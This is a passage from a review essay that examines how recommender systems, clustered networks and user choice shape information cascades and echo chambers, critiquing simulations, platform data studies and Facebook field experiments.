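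The remaining difference is suggestive but not strong evidence. There were only ten runs per condition, and the standard deviations were between 0.14 and 0.17. Because the runs shared networks and starting opinions, overlapping ranges don't rule out a real effect. However, the main statistical tests cover the comparison that doesn't control for exposure. The study also has no condition with random recommendations, which would help to show whether similarity matters or whether contact with any new person has the same effect.

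Repulsion also appears in simulations that use language models. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tested three models separately, a post from the opposite side moved the simulated reader further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases. Adding a dismissive sentence to a post cut the average movement of disagreeing readers towards its author from 0.23 to 0.06. The models therefore contain something like a repulsion rule, but nobody chose its strength, which varies between models. Comparing these reactions with those of real readers would be more informative than running the simulation with more agents.

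### Division without a recommender

In other models, a population divides without a recommender. *A minimalistic model of bias, polarization and misinformation in social networks* (Sikder, Smith and colleagues, 2020) assumes that most people update their beliefs without bias, while a minority reject information that conflicts with their existing beliefs. In the model, this minority is enough to make polarisation permanent.

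Hostility between groups can also polarise a network. In Weron and Szwabiński (2022), *Opinion Evolution in Divided Community*, people conform to their own group and oppose the other, and polarisation requires a critical number of hostile ties. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* applies a similar idea to choices such as whether to wear a mask. People see what both groups have chosen before choosing, and the resulting cascade ends in consensus or a partisan split, depending on the sizes of the groups and how strongly people like their own group and dislike the other. Both models start with two groups, so they explain how groups come to disagree but not how they form.

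*Cascades across networks are sufficient for the formation of echo chambers* (2021) presents a model in which a single cascade can produce echo chambers. People only need to find the person sharing the information credible. They don't have to be biased, interact repeatedly or change whom they follow. The effect is stronger when information takes more rounds of sharing to spread across the network.

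A simpler calculation, which does not use that model's rules, shows why the number of rounds might matter. Suppose people hear a claim from one neighbour and have a 90% chance of adopting that neighbour's opinion of it and a 10% chance of adopting the opposite one. Two people separated by d steps of the cascade then agree with probability

½(1 + 0.8ᵈ)

Two people agree with probability 90% if one heard the claim from the other, but only 55% if they are ten steps apart. Distant parts of the network therefore end up with nearly unrelated opinions. If everyone had heard the claim directly from the same source, any two people would agree with probability 82%.

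In this example, the cascade creates the echo chambers because opinions settle along existing links as the information spreads. Someone who later examined the network would find like-minded neighbours and a record of posts passing between them, and could easily but wrongly conclude that the echo chambers had shaped the cascade.

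## Simulations in which recommenders or close communities enlarge cascades

In the recommendation control model, cascades collapse as φ approaches π/2, but they can grow in other simulations. Fonseca and Santos (2024), in *The Impact of Recommender Systems and Homophily in Information Diffusion*, modelled groups with adjustable homophily and compared different forms of recommendation. They found that content-based recommenders, which match posts to users by what the posts contain, can make cascades larger. These recommenders also changed a minority group's chance of starting a large cascade. The published abstract describes the model as preliminary. It does not report the size of either effect or whether the minority group's chance rose or fell.

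### How matching posts to readers could enlarge a cascade

The branching calculation used earlier for two communities suggests one way a recommender could enlarge cascades. Suppose again that every share shows a post to eight people, however the recommender chooses them. Half the population is interested in the topic and shares with a chance of 0.12, and the other half shares with a chance of 0.08. If the eight viewers are a random mix, each share causes 0.8 more on average, and the average cascade has five shares. If the recommender picks three-quarters of the viewers from the interested half, the average cascade rises to 8.3 shares. If it picks all of them from that half, the average is 25.

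Separating the two groups had a similar effect in the earlier example, but only for cascades that began in the keener group. A content-based recommender chooses viewers by their interest in the post, regardless of who wrote it. The recommendation control model has no such mechanism, because its receiving filter doesn't depend on the opinion of the post.

Matching could matter even more to a minority. Suppose 10% of users belong to a minority whose members share a certain post with probability 0.2, while everyone else shares it with probability 0.05. With random viewers, each share causes only 0.52 more on average, so the post soon dies out. If the recommender draws more than half of the eight viewers from the minority, each share causes more than one other on average at first, and a large cascade becomes possible. However, the cascade may stall when it runs out of minority members who have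 not seen the post.

A recommender that relies on past interactions can instead limit the reach of a minority's posts. *Authenticity and exclusion* (2024) simulated a recommender that used counts of earlier interactions between users. People in the same group interacted more and more with each other, so the recommender increasingly showed them each other's posts. The majority had more members to show posts to, and its posts on professional topics got more recommendations than the minority's. The simulation counted recommendations, not shares, but a post that fewer people see has fewer chances to start a cascade.

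### How a tight cluster gives an item momentum

In *Echo chambers and viral misinformation*, Törnberg (2018) used the linear threshold model to test whether a close community could enlarge cascades without a recommender. The standard network had 100 users with an average of eight mutual links each, and 20 of the users formed a cluster.

Each cascade began with one random member of the cluster and all of that member's contacts. Törnberg counted it as a success if more than half the network ended up sharing the item, and repeated every setting 1,000 times on new networks. The main experiments varied three things:

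- the threshold for sharing
- the cluster's isolation, meaning the fraction of its outside links that the program replaced with links inside it
- the cluster's receptiveness, meaning how far its members' threshold lay below everyone else's

Törnberg calls isolation "network polarization" and receptiveness "opinion polarization", but the model has one cluster in a general population rather than two opposed camps.

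With a threshold of 0.27 and no difference in receptiveness, about 65% of cascades succeeded in a random network. The success rate rose to more than 85% when the program had moved about 60% of the cluster's outside links inside, but fell quickly once it had moved more than 70%.

The network settings show where the momentum comes from. The table gives approximate averages calculated from them.

| Outside links moved inside | A member's contacts in the cluster | A member's contacts outside | Users sharing at the start | Of these, cluster members |
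|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 9.3 | 2.6 | 13 | 10 |
| 85% | 12.5 | 1.0 | 14.5 | 13.5 |

At 60%, half the cluster shares the item before anyone has to be persuaded. A typical remaining member has about 12 contacts, four or five of whom are already sharing it, so most of the cluster soon follows. Once the whole cluster is sharing, roughly 13% of outsiders reach their threshold at once and help to persuade others. At 85%, the item spreads through the cluster just as easily, but the cluster persuades only about 3% of outsiders at once because it has few links to them.

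Törnberg checked the order in which users became active and found that in successful cascades, nearly all the early sharers belonged to the cluster, and sharing outside it peaked around the sixth or seventh step.

But some of the rise from 65% to 85% in the table probably comes from starting each cascade with 13 sharers instead of nine. Each cascade starts with all the contacts of one cluster member, and members gain contacts when a link to the outside is replaced by a link with both ends in the cluster. Swapping links in a way that left everyone with eight contacts would make the comparison fairer.

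Isolating a cluster enlarged cascades more when its members were receptive. As a control, Törnberg gave the lower threshold to random users across the network instead, and the cluster then helped much less. A receptive cluster did best with more outside links, since its members needed less encouragement from each other. But if they were receptive enough, isolating them hardly helped.

Törnberg also ran the model on 7,400 networks generated from politicians' retweets, with parties as the clusters (37 in total). Success again peaked when isolation was around 0.55 to 0.6. These networks have several clusters and very uneven numbers of links, so the pattern does not depend on the artificial network. But parties also differ in other ways, and a party whose members retweet a lot may have many links both inside and outside the party.

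All these cascades start inside the cluster. When 60% of its outside links have moved inside, only about 22% of a typical member's contacts are outsiders. That is below the threshold of 0.27, so the member would not share an item from outside even if all of those outsiders had shared it. A rumour could therefore spread from the cluster even when it is very hard for a correction to get in.

### Rebuilding X's ranker

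Li and Gao tested whether the way X ranks posts favours misinformation. They used 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election and labelled posts by the websites they linked to, because nobody has checked most claims when a post first appears. Only about 2.2% of the posts linked to a site on their lists of low-credibility sources and mainstream news outlets.

The paper's explanation is based on the weighted sum that X uses to score posts. Under the 2023 weights, a predicted like counts 1/27 as much as a predicted reply, however many replies the post is expected to get, so enough likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies. Li and Gao regard replies and quotes as thoughtful responses and likes and reposts as instant reactions. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies averaged 33% of combined replies, reposts and quotes for low-credibility posts and 46% for mainstream posts.

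To see what a different scoring rule would do, they trained a neural network to predict four reactions to each post from 18 features of the post and its author. A post's score then determined how many times the simulated platform showed it. A post with a median score was shown about 101 times under X's rule. Each post had a 22% chance of getting any reactions. If it got any, the program chose the number at random, around the level implied by the network's predictions and how often the post was shown.

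The simulator reproduced the observed averages fairly well. For example, in a set of labelled posts, low-credibility posts got 22.1% of the simulated exposure and 20.6% of the recorded impressions on X.

#### Why changing the weights did little

Li and Gao prove that any rule with fixed exchange rates between reactions ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum. They then tested 2,083 sets of weights. About 74% shifted exposure towards low-credibility posts. Their own threshold rule shifted exposure away from such posts, and only 1% of the sets achieved at least half that shift. Ignoring likes and reposts altogether achieved 6.9% of it. The weights that X published in August 2026 made no statistically clear difference.

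Ignoring likes and reposts may have had a small effect because they contribute only about 14% of the score, given the average predictions that Li and Gao report for low-credibility posts. Replies contribute most of the rest. The best set of weights achieved 75% of the threshold rule's effect, but it counted only quotes and would have produced a very different feed.

#### What the threshold rule changed

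The threshold rule lowers a post's whole score if the post is unlikely to attract replies and quotes:

S′ = S / (1 + e^(−(L − θ)/0.5))

S is the original score, L is the part of S that comes from replies and quotes, and θ is the threshold. Li and Gao set θ to 1 in their main test, so a post with L = 1 keeps half its score and a post with L = 0 keeps 12%.

They compared the rules on 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 mainstream posts, with 100 simulations of each rule. Relative to mainstream posts, low-credibility posts lost an average of 38 exposures and about nine reactions each. Two other rules that made likes and reposts count for less when replies were scarce had smaller effects, of 16 and three exposures. Halving the weight on replies increased the relative exposure of low-credibility posts by 1.5.

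The 38 exposures overstate what would happen in a feed of limited size, because the simulator scales each rule's scores by their own median and does not keep total exposure constant. When Li and Gao held the total constant, the share going to low-credibility posts fell by 5.0% and the share going to mainstream posts rose by 3.9%. These relative changes imply that the low-credibility share fell from about 44% of exposure to about 42%. With θ raised to 2, it fell by 8.1%.

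Low-credibility posts on X already averaged about a third as many impressions as mainstream ones, and the rule widens that gap, although Li and Gao describe the result as narrowing it.

Their evidence that the effect depends on replies is also mixed. A placebo rule that required enough likes and reposts moved 12.1 fewer exposures than the real rule. Measured against the main result of 38, the placebo still had about two-thirds of the effect. Much of the benefit may come from favouring posts with strong predictions in general, which mainstream posts tend to have.

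The threshold rule did not single out false claims. Among the 400 posts that a language model rated, the rule moved those rated misleading down slightly less than the others. The result was similar for posts with Community Notes, the fact-checks that X users write.

A reply also isn't necessarily thoughtful. In the invented example used to explain X's feed, the quarrelsome post scored about three times as high as the agreeable one under the 2023 weights, and it scores 14 times as high under the threshold rule with θ = 1. Users might then see more posts from political opponents, but mainly the ones that start arguments.

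Li and Gao's simulation measures how much exposure low-credibility posts get. It does not test how far posts spread between opinion groups, because the simulated users have no opinions and do not follow each other. The paper's "cascade size" is the number of reactions to the original post, since reposting it does not bring it new viewers. Changing the population from 25,000 to 100,000 users therefore made no difference to the results.

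### Why these results differ from the collapse at π/2

| Simulation | Effect of the recommender on deliveries | Feed space | What it takes to share | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliveira and colleagues | Only removes them | Nothing takes the place of a blocked post | One exposure | Largest cascade in a run |
| Törnberg | None, as the model has no recommender | No limit | Enough of a user's contacts sharing | How often an item reached more than half the network |
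| Li and Gao | Adds or removes them according to a post's score | Fixed only in the test of exposure shares | One exposure, with no onward spread | Exposures and reactions per post |

The first difference is enough to explain the collapse, because the receiving filter withholds posts without showing them to other people instead. Törnberg's model moves links without deleting any, so even the most isolated cluster keeps plenty of contacts. X's ranker can show a post to more people when it predicts a strong response. Near the point where cascades sustain themselves, a small increase in viewers can make cascades much larger. In the branching example with eight viewers per share and a 0.1 chance of sharing, a ninth viewer doubles the average cascade from five shares to ten.

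When people's feeds are full, a platform can show one post to more people only by showing other posts to fewer, and hiding a post makes room for another. If the recommendation control model had to fill a fixed number of places in each feed, moving φ from 0 to 3π/8 would have no effect at the start of the main experiment. The filter at first gives every link the same chance of delivery, so lowering that chance would not change which posts filled the feed. The fall in cascade size as φ approaches π/2 therefore depends heavily on letting feeds go empty.

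When feed space is limited, a recommender can still affect how evenly posts share it. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) compared six ways of ranking posts in a simulated social network. Ranking by popularity concentrated exposure on a few posts and creators, and posts that drew early reactions then got more exposure. Collaborative filtering, which recommends what users with similar behaviour liked, kept nearly all active posts in circulation. The size of the difference depended on settings such as feed length and how long posts lasted.

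When a recommender concentrates views on a few posts, the largest cascade can grow while most cascades shrink. Suppose 1,000 users each see ten posts a day and together write 1,000. If views are spread evenly, each post gets ten. If ten posts take half of all the views, they get 500 each, and the other 990 get about five each. A researcher who recorded only the largest cascade would probably report that the recommender had helped information spread, although nearly every post had lost about half its views.

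Törnberg's cluster helps an item spread because users in that model need repeated exposure. The two communities in the model of Oliveira and colleagues cannot help in this way, because their users need only one exposure. But adding a threshold to the second model would not necessarily produce larger cascades. If four of the accounts that a user follows share an item, then at φ = 3π/8 and with the opinions of the main experiment, the user has a 47% chance of receiving it at least once but only a 10% chance of receiving it from two or more of them. A threshold would therefore make the blocked posts more damaging unless the recommender also concentrated deliveries within a group.

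Törnberg counts a cascade as successful only if it includes at least 31 people outside the cluster of 20, so the success rate measures whether items leave the cluster. The maximum cascade size used by Oliveira and colleagues often cannot show whether items spread between groups. Törnberg's model is therefore better evidence about such spread, even though it has no recommender. In that model, moderate isolation helped items leave the cluster.

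## Cascades recorded on real platforms

Researchers can check these simulations against records of real posts. Oliveira and colleagues tuned the recommendation control model until its cascades were about as large as those in two Twitter datasets. Other researchers have measured more directly whether cascades stay among like-minded people.

### Fitting the recommendation control model to Twitter

Minici, Cinus and colleagues (2022) assembled both datasets in *Cascade-based Echo Chamber Detection*, using follow links and retweets from two heated debates, one about Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union and the other about vaccination in Italy in 2018.

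Oliveira and colleagues ran the model on each real follow network, with conflicting posting, rewiring and evenly spread initial opinions. To match the recorded distribution of cascade sizes, they searched for values of φ, the innovation probability μ, the opinion step Δ and the number of steps using a genetic algorithm, which keeps varying and recombining the best settings found so far.

They scored each attempt by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose 60% of recorded cascades and 61% of simulated ones have at most two sharers. If the gap is smaller at all other sizes, the distance is 0.01. By a common rule of thumb, a distance under 0.05 is a good fit.

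| | Brexit, May–July 2016 | Italian vaccine debate, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 7,589 | 14,315 |
| Follow links | 532,460 | 1,714,180 |
| Cascades | 19,963 | 43,923 |
| Largest cascade | 256 | 1,468 |
| Best φ | 1.366 | 2.863 |
| Best μ | 0.658 | 0.093 |
| Best Δ | 0.373 | 0.724 |
| Distance from the recorded sizes | 0.0036 | 0.0139 |
| Final bimodality coefficient | 0.89 | 0.62 |

Both distances are far below 0.05, but the largest cascades barely affect them because there are so few. The average Brexit cascade had 3.6 sharers, according to Minici and colleagues. Making the 72 largest Brexit cascades ten times bigger would change the distance by at most 0.0036, no more than the reported distance. In the vaccine data, the same is true of roughly the 600 largest.

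Oliveira and colleagues write in their preprint that the model fits at least 99% of the recorded cascade sizes well. But their main experiment measured the maximum cascade size, which depends on the rest, where the fit is poor.

The calibrated model also differs from the one in the main experiment, where links were fixed and everyone started at −1 or 1. The calibration did not use aligned posting. A good fit in the calibration therefore lends little support to the main experiment's results.

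### Opposite settings for the same platform

The two best values of φ differ by 1.497, nearly the maximum possible. The receiving filter repeats every π, so two settings can differ by at most π/2, or about 1.571.

| Chance of delivery | Gap 0 | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1 | Gap 1.5 | Gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit, φ = 1.366 | 4% | 30% | 96% | 70% | 4% |
| Vaccines, φ = 2.863 | 92% | 76% | 8% | 24% | 92% |

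Taken literally, the results mean that Twitter's recommender hid nearly all posts between people with identical opinions in the British debate and delivered nearly all of them in the Italian one. Twitter may have changed its feed in the two years between the debates, but it is very unlikely to have changed it that much.

At the Brexit setting, φ = 1.366, posts pass most easily between people whose opinions are 1 apart. This also fits badly with other evidence from the same data, in which Minici and colleagues found two communities whose members mostly retweeted the same side and had few links to everyone else.

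Oliveira and colleagues could not guarantee that they had found the best fit, but chance in the search is probably not the whole explanation, because φ came out about the same within each dataset whatever the length of the memory list. Cascade sizes may contain little information about who receives whose posts. With evenly spread opinions, the Brexit setting delivers 44% of posts and the vaccine setting 58%, so the two differ much less in how many posts arrive than in who gets them. Fitting the model again with a filter that ignores opinions could test this. If that filter matched the recorded sizes equally well, the sizes could not be used to infer the recommender's preferences.

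### Too many new posts and very large steps

The Brexit value of μ, the fraction of posts that are new, fails a check in the preprint. The number of cascades divided by the total number of shares should be an upper bound on μ. The vaccine data satisfy this, with a fitted μ of 0.093 and a bound of 0.144, but the fitted value for Brexit is 0.658, more than twice the bound of 0.272.

Oliveira and colleagues suspect that the Brexit cascades are incomplete. The original collection had no retweets, so Minici and colleagues gathered them later. They kept only retweets that contained one of the 100 most used Brexit hashtags and came from users with at least five tweets.

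Another possible reason is that the smallest cascade in either dataset has two sharers, so posts that nobody retweeted are missing. Including them would raise the bound. About 83,000 unretweeted Brexit posts would be enough to raise it to 0.658, and that number seems plausible for a referendum campaign. The mismatch may therefore be due more to the data than to the model.

The fitted opinion steps are harder to defend. In the vaccine simulation, one post moves a reader by 0.724, more than a third of the distance between the two extremes. Steps this large may create two peaks by themselves, because anyone above 0.276 who moves up reaches the limit at once. This makes the simulation's match with real data less encouraging. Its final bimodality coefficient of 0.62 falls within the range of 0.60 to 0.67 that the group had earlier found in real data on the vaccine debate, even though the search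 did not aim for a match.

Even a perfect match in cascade sizes would not show what caused those sizes, because the model of Gleeson and colleagues produces a similar pattern with users who have no opinions. Researchers need to know who shared the content to find out whether cascades cross between groups.

### Sharing trees on Facebook

In an early study, *Echo chambers in the age of misinformation*, Del Vicario, Bessi and colleagues (2015) followed posts from 67 public Facebook pages from 2010 to 2014. Some pages carried science news and the others conspiracy theories. For each post, the researchers reconstructed the tree of who had shared it from whom.

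Each user's score ranged from −1, for someone who liked only science posts, to 1, for someone who liked only conspiracy posts. When a share links two users, the "edge homogeneity" of that link is the product of their scores. Two users who both score 0.8 have an edge homogeneity of 0.64, while users who score 0.8 and −0.5 have an edge homogeneity of −0.4. A negative value means that the post passed between a user who leaned towards science and one who leaned towards conspiracy.

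Content almost never spread between the science and conspiracy groups. Negative links were extremely rare, and no cascade had a negative average. Cascades could still grow large, with up to 952 sharers for science content and 2,422 for conspiracy content.

The main exception was at the start of some cascades, where the first sharer leaned the opposite way from the page that had published the post. Everyone further along the path leaned the same way as the first sharer, so the post crossed between groups only once.

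More uniform cascades were not always larger. Science cascades were largest when their average homogeneity was between 0.5 and 0.8, but conspiracy cascades were largest at about 0.25. Two users who each give three-quarters of their likes to conspiracy posts have a homogeneity of 0.25, so conspiracy stories may have spread furthest among people with fairly mixed tastes.

The scores exaggerate the division somewhat. They come from likes on the same pages whose posts the researchers followed, so the fans of a page will appear like-minded almost by definition. Science and conspiracy pages are also not two sides of one dispute, so someone who never likes a science page may not oppose science.

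Del Vicario and colleagues also built a model in which users share an item if it is close enough to their own opinion, and items pass only along links between similar people. It matched the recorded cascade sizes reasonably well without a recommender, but its starting groups of sharers were already about as large as the recorded cascades. By the paper's own formula, when half of the links join similar people, an average cascade grows to at most about 1.7 times the size of its starting group, so the starting sizes account for much of the match.

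### Brazil's impeachment debate

In *Quantifying echo chamber effects in information spreading over political communication networks*, Cota, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) studied the dispute over the 2016 impeachment of Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. They built a network of who mentioned whom from 12 million tweets. They kept the 31,412 users, about a tenth of the total, who could all reach one another through chains of mentions.

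Each user's position, calculated from the hashtags in their tweets, correlated at 0.89 with the average position of the people they mentioned and at 0.80 with that of the tweets that mentioned them. These correlations are striking because people can mention opponents to argue with them, whereas a retweet usually signals approval.

The researchers left retweets out of this network and simulated the spread of information on it instead. One user started with a message, and each later mention had a fixed chance of passing it on. The simulation used the real times of the mentions, so a message could not travel along a conversation that had already ended.

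In the simulations, moderate supporters of impeachment reached up to four times as many people as its opponents. Users who reached more people also reached a wider range of opinions. Cota and colleagues interpret this as evidence that some users can break out of their echo chambers. The causation could run either way, since a message that reaches more people has more chances to reach people with different opinions.

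The real retweets do not show the same advantage. The researchers divided each user's retweets by the number of tweets that user had sent and found no evident relationship with political position. The fourfold difference may therefore apply to conversations and not to how posts spread on Twitter.

### Comparing platforms

If recommenders create echo chambers, platforms that rely heavily on them might be more divided than others. Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues compared Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab in *The echo chamber effect on social media* (2021), using more than 100 million posts and interactions from over a million users. On Facebook and Twitter, users tended to be connected to others who shared their leaning. Reddit and Gab each had one main cluster of users, left-leaning on Reddit and right-leaning on Gab.

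Cinelli and colleagues also simulated the spread of information on these networks. On Facebook and Twitter, a message mostly reached people with the same leaning as its first sender. On Reddit and Gab, the audience's average leaning was about the same whoever sent the message.

The researchers conclude that platforms built around social networks and news feed algorithms favour echo chambers, but the datasets they compared also differed in topic and in what counted as a link. The Twitter data were about abortion and the main Facebook data about vaccines. A link meant following someone on Twitter, replying to them on Reddit, and commenting on the same post on Facebook or Gab. When the researchers compared Facebook and Reddit on general news, Facebook was still more segregated, so topic alone does not explain the gap.

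On Gab, a message that reaches a typical cross-section of users reaches mostly people on the right. Cinelli and colleagues point out that a platform may look undivided because the whole platform is one echo chamber.

The same problem affects more recent work on Bluesky, where users can choose chronological or custom feeds. *Elite Proxies, Algorithmic Bottlenecks, and Multi-Platform Information Cascades* (2026) examined posts about that year's war in Iran and found that attention on Bluesky covered 96.1% of the crisis events studied. It attributes this partly to Bluesky having no platform-wide algorithm that maximises engagement. But this coverage doesn't show that posts reached people with opposed opinions, and the paper notes that Bluesky's early users were heavily academic, journalistic and left-leaning. Posts could still spread widely there. One of the two most popular, a joke about President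 Trump repeating himself, got 1,284 reposts.

### Retweets within and between camps

Minici and colleagues used their Twitter data to detect echo chambers automatically. Their method looks for communities that explain both who follows whom and who retweets the same posts. It found two echo chambers in the Brexit data and two more in tweets about Italy's 2016 constitutional referendum. The vaccine data had two echo chambers and two looser communities, one of them made up of news organisations.

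This is good evidence that like-minded groups existed, but it does not measure spread between groups. The method assumes that an item spreads only in communities that share its leaning. The researchers also kept only strongly partisan tweets, so a neutral news story that circulated on both sides would not have been in the data.

The data also make it hard to see one of the recommender's most important effects, which is showing users posts from outside their follow network. When a user retweeted a post that nobody they followed had shared, Minici and colleagues added a follow link to account for it. The user might have found the post through a recommendation, a search or a news site, but in the dataset it seems to have come from someone they followed. Counting the added links would roughly show how much information travelled outside the original follow network.

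Estimates of echo chambers also depend on how strict the test is. *Entropy-based detection of Twitter echo chambers* (2023) studied the debate about Covid-19 vaccination and discarded any pattern that a statistical model of chance could explain. The remaining echo chambers contained a small fraction of active users, but those users played a large part in retweeting, so a few busy groups can make a debate look more divided than most of its participants are.

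In the largest recent study, *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (2026), Li, Wan and colleagues analysed 543 million retweets and quote tweets about the 2020 US presidential election. They placed news outlets on a scale from −3 (extreme left) to 3 (extreme right) and gave each user the average score of the outlets they retweeted. The data come from before Twitter became X. Oliveira and colleagues note that X now restricts data collection, which makes newer posts hard to study.

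Left-leaning users gave 90% of their news retweets to outlets on the left and 4% to outlets on the right. Right-leaning users, the right-wing group nearest the centre, gave 68% to the right and 23% to the left. Among the most connected 1% of users, the two largest communities in the retweet network had averages that stayed near −1 on the left and ranged from 1.4 to 1.8 on the right.

The scoring method produces some of these differences. A user can average close to −3 only by retweeting almost exclusively extreme-left outlets, so it is expected that the extreme-left group gave them 98% of its retweets. A user with an average near the centre can retweet a broad mix of outlets. The scores also cover only about an eighth of the records, because most tweets did not involve an outlet on the list.

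Li and colleagues report that people on the left who retweeted more distant outlets tended to move further left afterwards, while those in the centre and on the right tended to move further right. They think this suggests that broader engagement goes with stronger polarisation, but stress that the finding is an association.

Chance may explain part of this result. A user who usually retweets left-leaning outlets might happen to retweet two articles from right-leaning outlets in one period, which would move the user's score to the right and count as broad engagement. If the user then went back to normal, the score would move left again without any change in the user's opinions. The analysis included people with as few as two scored retweets in the first period, whose scores could swing widely in this way.

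These figures show which outlets people retweeted, but they do not describe cascades because they do not follow a post from one person to the next. A story from a left-leaning newspaper could reach a conservative through a long chain of liberals or directly from the newspaper's account, and the figures would not distinguish the two.

### Moderately diverse cascades come back most often

In a much larger study, *Do Cascades Recur?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2016) used Facebook's own records to examine more than 5 billion reshares of popular image memes in 2014. They grouped near-identical copies and looked for memes that became popular again after a lull. Of the memes that first appeared that year, 40% had at least one such revival.

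A meme was most likely to return if its first sharers came from a moderately diverse mix of countries. The researchers measured this diversity by entropy, which is low when most sharers come from one country and high when they are spread evenly over many. Recurrence peaked at an entropy of about 3, which is equivalent to an even spread over eight countries if they measured entropy in bits.

This peak at moderate appeal resembles the intermediate optimum in the theory of complex contagion, but it probably has a different cause. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a narrowly appealing meme never spreads far, while a very appealing one reaches so many people at first that few are left for a second burst. They reproduced a similar peak in a simulation where each exposure acted independently, so reinforcement isn't needed to produce one.

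The study is only indirect evidence about polarised networks because it measured diversity of country and gender rather than opinion, and the effect of gender was tiny. It also measured whether memes came back, not how many people they reached in total. Similar sharers passed memes on slightly faster, with a correlation of 0.08 between the diversity of each 100 consecutive sharers and the time they took.

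The average meme in the study's full dataset existed in 1,379 copies, because people often uploaded an image again instead of resharing it. Other datasets that follow only the shares of one post would record these copies as separate cascades. They would underestimate the size of the largest cascades and could miss spread between groups, for example if an opponent posted a screenshot of a post to mock it.

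### Recommendation or choice?

Researchers have explained similar records in different ways. Del Vicario and colleagues wrote in 2015 that homogeneity drives the spread of content. The published version, *The spreading of misinformation online* (Vicario, Bessi and colleagues, 2016), attributes the spread to selective exposure, people's preference for content that suits them. Brugnoli, Cinelli and colleagues (2019), in *Recursive patterns in online echo chambers*, studied 1.2 million Facebook users and likewise concluded that people form two camps by avoiding challenges to their beliefs. Cinelli and colleagues put more weight on platform design. Walter Quattrociocchi co-wrote all of these papers.

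Records of shares don't show whether the recommender hid an article from a user or the user saw it and chose not to repost it. Suppose Finn, who opposes the tram, follows several supporters who together post ten articles in a week. If he reposts one, the dataset of reposts is identical whether the recommender showed him two of the articles or all ten.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what the platform showed Finn. Facebook (2015) published such averages for users who described themselves as liberal or conservative. The other side accounted for 29.5% of the serious news stories that these users' friends shared, 28.9% of those in their feeds and 24.9% of those they clicked on. By these figures, ranking reduced the opposing share by about 2%, and users' choice of what to click reduced it by another 14%. Users' choice of friends also mattered, since only 23% of those friends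 were on the other side.

In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) compared all the political news that 208 million US users could have seen during the 2020 election with what appeared in their feeds and what they engaged with. Segregation between liberal and conservative audiences was high and rose at each step.

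*Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter to the journal Science, disputes that this shows Facebook's ranking increased segregation, arguing that ranking did not increase partisan segregation overall in the period studied. A longer critique, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, adds that an experiment from the same election found less political content from like-minded sources in the ranked feed than in a chronological one.

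The dispute is partly about whether to measure segregation by website or by article. If liberals share one article from a newspaper and conservatives share another, the newspaper's audience looks mixed even though nobody on either side saw the other's article. According to the longer critique, many earlier studies understated segregation because they measured it by website. The same problem could affect Li and colleagues' Twitter results, which are based on scores for outlets rather than articles.

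Even complete records of what people saw would not fully separate the effects of recommendation and choice, because each week's feed depends on a user's earlier choices, which depended on earlier feeds. Finn's feed may show him only two articles because he has scrolled past such articles for months. But he may have scrolled past them because the recommender always put them low in his feed, and he may follow few supporters because it never suggested any. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change the feed for a random group of users and compare them with the rest.

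## Audits and field experiments on real feeds

Researchers have run field experiments of this kind on Facebook, Instagram and X. They have also run audits, in which they leave the recommender unchanged and compare what it shows with a baseline, usually the newest posts from the accounts a user follows.

Experiments on real feeds have mostly measured attitudes rather than sharing. A common measure is affective polarisation, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. This differs from polarisation of opinions, since two people can agree on most policies and still dislike each other's parties.

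### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to run several experiments on consenting US users around the 2020 presidential election. The lead academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

Guess and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for up to three months. The change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their engagement with the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes (recounted in Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). In another experiment, Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This reduced the political news people saw but had no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions.

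The experiment with reshares nearly cut its participants off from cascades, since a post that has passed through several users normally arrives as a reshare. But the participants were scattered, and almost everyone around them could still pass posts on, so the cascades would have continued with little change.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that targeted like-minded content, which neither of the previous two did. It had 23,377 users, about half of whom got an altered feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. A Facebook classifier scored every user from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and each page and group got the average score of its audience. In the altered feed, the researchers ranked every post from friends, pages and groups on the participant's side lower, including non-political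 posts.

| Posts seen on a typical day | Usual feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 143 | 92 |
| From sources on the other side | 55 | 71 |
| From sources on neither side | 68 | 92 |
| Total | 267 | 255 |

The figures in the second and third rows are the reported percentages multiplied by the totals, so they are approximate. Posts from the other side replaced only about 16 of the 51 like-minded posts that disappeared each day. Feeds like Facebook's drew mainly on accounts that people already followed, and few of those were on the other side, so a recommender that only ranks posts from followed accounts can't do much to show people the other side's posts.

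The altered feed had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance, which included affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Smaller effects remain possible, though seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations.

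The results on engagement are more relevant to the spread of information. People with the altered feed commented on and reshared posts from the other side slightly more in total, by 0.04 standard deviations. But they engaged with a smaller share of the posts they saw from the other side, and with a larger share of the like-minded posts they saw. Engagement with the other side therefore seems to increase less than exposure does. Some of that engagement was presumably argument in the comments, which does not add to a cascade.

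Nyhan and colleagues offer several reasons why attitudes didn't change. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median US user saw, and news 6.7%. People also get information elsewhere, and their views are hard to shift during a heated election. The participants had already used Facebook, many for years, and three months of a different feed could not show how that earlier use had affected them. For ethical reasons, the researchers also tested only a reduction in like-minded content, and an increase might polarise people more than a reduction moderates them.

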